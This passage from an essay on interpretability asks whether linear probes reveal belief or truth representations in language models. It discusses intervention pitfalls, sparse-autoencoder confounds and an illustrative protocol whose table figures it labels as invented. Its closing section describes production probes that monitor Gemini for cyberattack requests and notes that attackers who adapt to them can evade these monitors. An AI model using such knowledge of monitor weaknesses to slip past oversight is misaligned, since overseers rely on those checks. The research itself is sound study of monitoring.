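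A verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE" is also a narrow kind of use. A belief should affect what else the model takes to be true, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* tests this with pairs of premises and hypotheses. One premise is that December falls in New York's winter, and its hypothesis is that New York's shortest days are in December. The researchers took Llama-2-13B's activations for the premise in layers 8 to 14 and shifted them towards "false" by the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. They then used the same direction to estimate the probability of the hypothesis. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, and those that contradicted it became more probable. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

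That effect is modest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, probes fitted with premises present gave such hypotheses an average probability of about 0.50 without the premise and 0.86 to 0.92 with it. If the larger model is similar, most of the premise's influence does not pass through the part of the direction that the researchers changed. The experiment is evidence that the position of one statement along the direction affects the position of the next, as inference would require. But the researchers measured the result with the probe rather than the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's writing would change.

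The same paper found a problem with coherence. The researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or with words made of random characters, neither of which should affect the hypothesis. For the 7-billion-parameter model on science questions, these premises shifted the outputs of the best probes fitted without context by roughly 70% to 120% as much as the real premise did. Probes fitted with premises present did better, at 43% to 67%. The paper concludes that describing these models as having beliefs on the basis of current probes would misrepresent them.

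The incoherence may come partly from the model. Its probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" moved 90% to 96% as much for irrelevant premises as for the real one. If random characters sway the model's judgement, a perfect probe would show the same incoherence, and failing the criterion would indicate a flaw in the model rather than the probe.

### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing activations within a chosen subspace can activate such pathways.

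Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary text, but raising it would shift the model's verdict towards "TRUE". The model normally computes that verdict from other activations. The direction (1, 1) separates true from false perfectly, because (1, 0) scores 1 and (−1, 0) scores −1. Adding (1, 1) to a false statement's activation gives (0, 1), which also scores 1, and the verdict shifts towards "TRUE". The direction therefore appears to be both decodable and used, even though the first coordinate never affects the output and the second is nonzero only when a researcher intervenes.

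Replacing the whole activation would reveal the problem. If the false statement's activation becomes (1, 0), copied from a real true statement, the second coordinate stays at 0 and the verdict does not change. When Marks and Tegmark replaced activations at the position where they later applied their shifts, the verdict did change, so the model uses something at that position. But the replacement copies everything there, so it doesn't show that the model uses the fitted directions.

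Deleting a property can also mislead, because the model may contain another copy of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that outputs 1 if either of two internal copies of its input is 1. Deleting one copy does not change the output, but setting either copy to 1 when the input is 0 does, which shows that the network uses both.

An intervention can also have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model favors the repeated name, choosing correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. At the second "John", a probe can detect from the activations that the name has appeared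 before. This information was an obvious possible cause of the error.

As Dahiya and Blondin subtracted more of the probe's direction at that position, accuracy fell steadily from 31.7% to 23.0%. Subtracting random directions, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels, left accuracy about the same. The duplication direction therefore affects the model's choice, but removing it makes the error worse. When they replaced the whole activation at that position with random numbers, the model on average preferred the correct name. So the error came from something at that position other than the property the probe had found. Dahiya and Blondin traced it to a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name.

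The importance of a position can also reverse during training. At the end of training, the same random replacement greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct name. Evidence that a model uses a pattern therefore applies to the version tested, and further training is a reason to repeat the test.

### Searching for counterexamples

A counterexample search looks for rival explanations that nobody has listed, whereas each control so far tests one that someone has already thought of. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran such a search on another concept, reasoning. Earlier studies had used sparse autoencoders to find features that were much more active on written reasoning than on ordinary text, and called them reasoning features. Written reasoning also contains words such as "wait" and "let's" unusually often,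 so the features might respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

Ma and colleagues required a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning and much less active on other text, not to respond to phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and to stay active when the reasoning is paraphrased. For each model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into the ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the setting. That range includes small effects and is based on whichever way of inserting words worked best. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

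The language model Gemini 3 Pro tested the remaining features. Given the texts and words that most activated a feature, it proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote text that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it no longer fitted. Text without reasoning counted against the feature if it reached at least half of the highest activation on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase counted against it if it stayed below 5%. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, and it classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to phrases such as "We are given".

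Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every feature it activates, so a simplified version drops any component below a fixed size. Suppose that a word like "wait" always contributes 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength but varies from text to text across 100 directions, typically contributing 0.1 along each. With a cut-off of 0.2, the word keeps most of its strength and about 95% of the other contributions disappear, so detecting the word becomes the easiest way to tell reasoning from ordinary text.

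The result is strong evidence against these 248 interpretations, but weaker evidence that the models lack reasoning features. The criteria are so strict that a few counterexamples are enough to reject a feature, and many useful concepts have borderline cases. The search needs a positive control, a feature whose meaning is beyond doubt and that passes the same test. Without one, a total of zero could mean that no feature can pass. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning might be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly.

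This kind of search should suit truth directions, because a factual statement usually has a clear truth value. A language model could write false statements meant to score high and true ones meant to score low, and people could check which are true. A direction that still separated true statements from false ones after many rounds would have passed a test that its discoverers did not design to favor it.

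### An ordered protocol for one hypothetical direction

Researchers can combine these standards into a sequence of tests. Suppose a researcher runs PCA on contrast pairs from 1,000 yes/no questions about geography and finds a direction, D, that splits the answers into two groups. The researcher claims that D represents what the model takes to be true. The results in the table are invented.

| Step | Rival explanation it tests | Result for D |
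|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim, layer and sign, then test on new questions | Luck, or picking the best of many attempts | 94% correct |
| 2. Compare with random directions, word counts and randomized networks | The data are easy to separate | At most 71% correct |
| 3. Repeat the search on different halves of the data | The result depends on the sample or the starting point | Runs agree on 98% of new questions |
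| 4. Add negations, paraphrases and combinations | Association between words, or wording | 91% correct |
| 5. Move to new subjects and contexts without refitting | A feature specific to geography | 88% correct |
| 6. Use cases where known rivals disagree with the model's view | Common opinion, the expected answer or a speaker's view | D follows common opinion on 80% of misconceptions |
| 7. Search for counterexamples | Rivals nobody has listed | A few failures, mostly on jokes |
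| 8. Intervene on the activations | The property is readable but unused | Moves ordinary verdicts by 0.6 |

The second step is cheap to carry out properly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for comparing a result with B randomized networks:

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomized networks matches the trained model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. This step doesn't require retraining the language model, and the researcher can reuse stored activations for many of the other comparisons.

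After five steps, D looks like a truth direction because it is accurate, handles negation, and works in chemistry and history. In the sixth step, the researcher collects common misconceptions that the model rejects, with reasons, when asked about them in several wordings. D still classifies 80% of them as true. The claim that D represents truth has therefore failed, and a better hypothesis is that it represents what most people would say. Because the misconceptions suggested this hypothesis, the later steps have to test it on new questions.

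In the eighth step, the researcher shifts activations along D and compares the effect with shifts of the same length along random directions. On ordinary facts, the shift along D moves the model's verdict by 0.6. On misconceptions, it changes the model's prediction of what most people would answer but not the model's own answer. Replacing whole activations with ones from real statements gives the same pattern, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of the shift. The researcher can conclude that the model represents common opinion and uses it to predict people's answers, though common opinion is not the concept the researcher started with.

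The order of the steps matters because common opinion and truth agree on geography questions. If the researcher had intervened on D with those questions straight after the first step, the verdict would have changed, and the researcher would have mistaken D for a truth direction that the model uses.

The protocol can also be inconclusive. The sixth step needs questions whose true answers people know and on which the model's view is clear from other evidence. For some models and subjects, there may be no such questions. The researcher could then report only that D represents either truth or common opinion.

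### Objections to the standard

One objection to requiring uniformity is that human beliefs may not meet that standard. We say that a person has beliefs about cities and about numbers without checking whether the brain stores them in the same way. A model could likewise track truth in different ways for different subjects and still be right about each.

Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. They require uniformity because people need to find and read the representation, and what counts as uniform depends on the tools available. For example, truth may become readable in later layers for complex sentences than for simple ones. A probe that reads one fixed layer would then fail on some sentences, while a method that read the right layer for each sentence could work on all of them and would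 count as uniform. So a failure of uniformity may be due to the probe rather than the model, though it still matters to anyone who wants to apply the probe to a new subject.

A deeper objection is that belief may be a matter of behaviour. Decision theorists infer beliefs from choices. If someone would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, they think rain is more likely, whatever is happening in their brain. On this view, a model has a belief if and only if its choices consistently fit that belief, whether a probe finds no trace of it or a perfect truth direction.

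Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this evidence is unusually poor for language models and that access to their internals is unusually good. A model cannot collect money and may not care about it. They also argued in 2024 that models don't plan over long periods and do little except produce text. That argument is weaker now that models work as agents on long tasks, where their choices can reveal what they take to be true. Cooney's translation tasks used such choices to test whether models believed what they denied. Choices can also mislead, because a model playing a character will choose as the character would. Studies are therefore most informative when they collect both behaviour and activations, which the use criterion already connects.

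The most practical objection is that a monitor only needs to detect something reliably, which requires no claim about concepts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They judged the probes by error rates on labelled requests, giving false alarms the most weight, and tested them on different kinds of data from those used to choose their thresholds. The best probes made about as few errors as a language model reading the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Having a language model judge the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain reduced the error further, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind, a decision that did not depend on whether they detect the concept of a cyberattack.

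The objection succeeds wherever labelled examples cover the cases the monitor will meet. For Gemini, existing probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so Kramár and colleagues had to design new types of probe. Even these did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. But the researchers could find and measure these failures, because people can recognize a request for help with a cyberattack.

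Nobody can build such a test set for statements that people can't check, and those statements are the reason to look for truth without labels. Trusting a probe on them means assuming that it responds to the same property there as on the statements people did check. That assumption is the claim that the probe has found a concept, and a developer who doesn't want to defend it has to restrict the monitor to cases like those in its test set.
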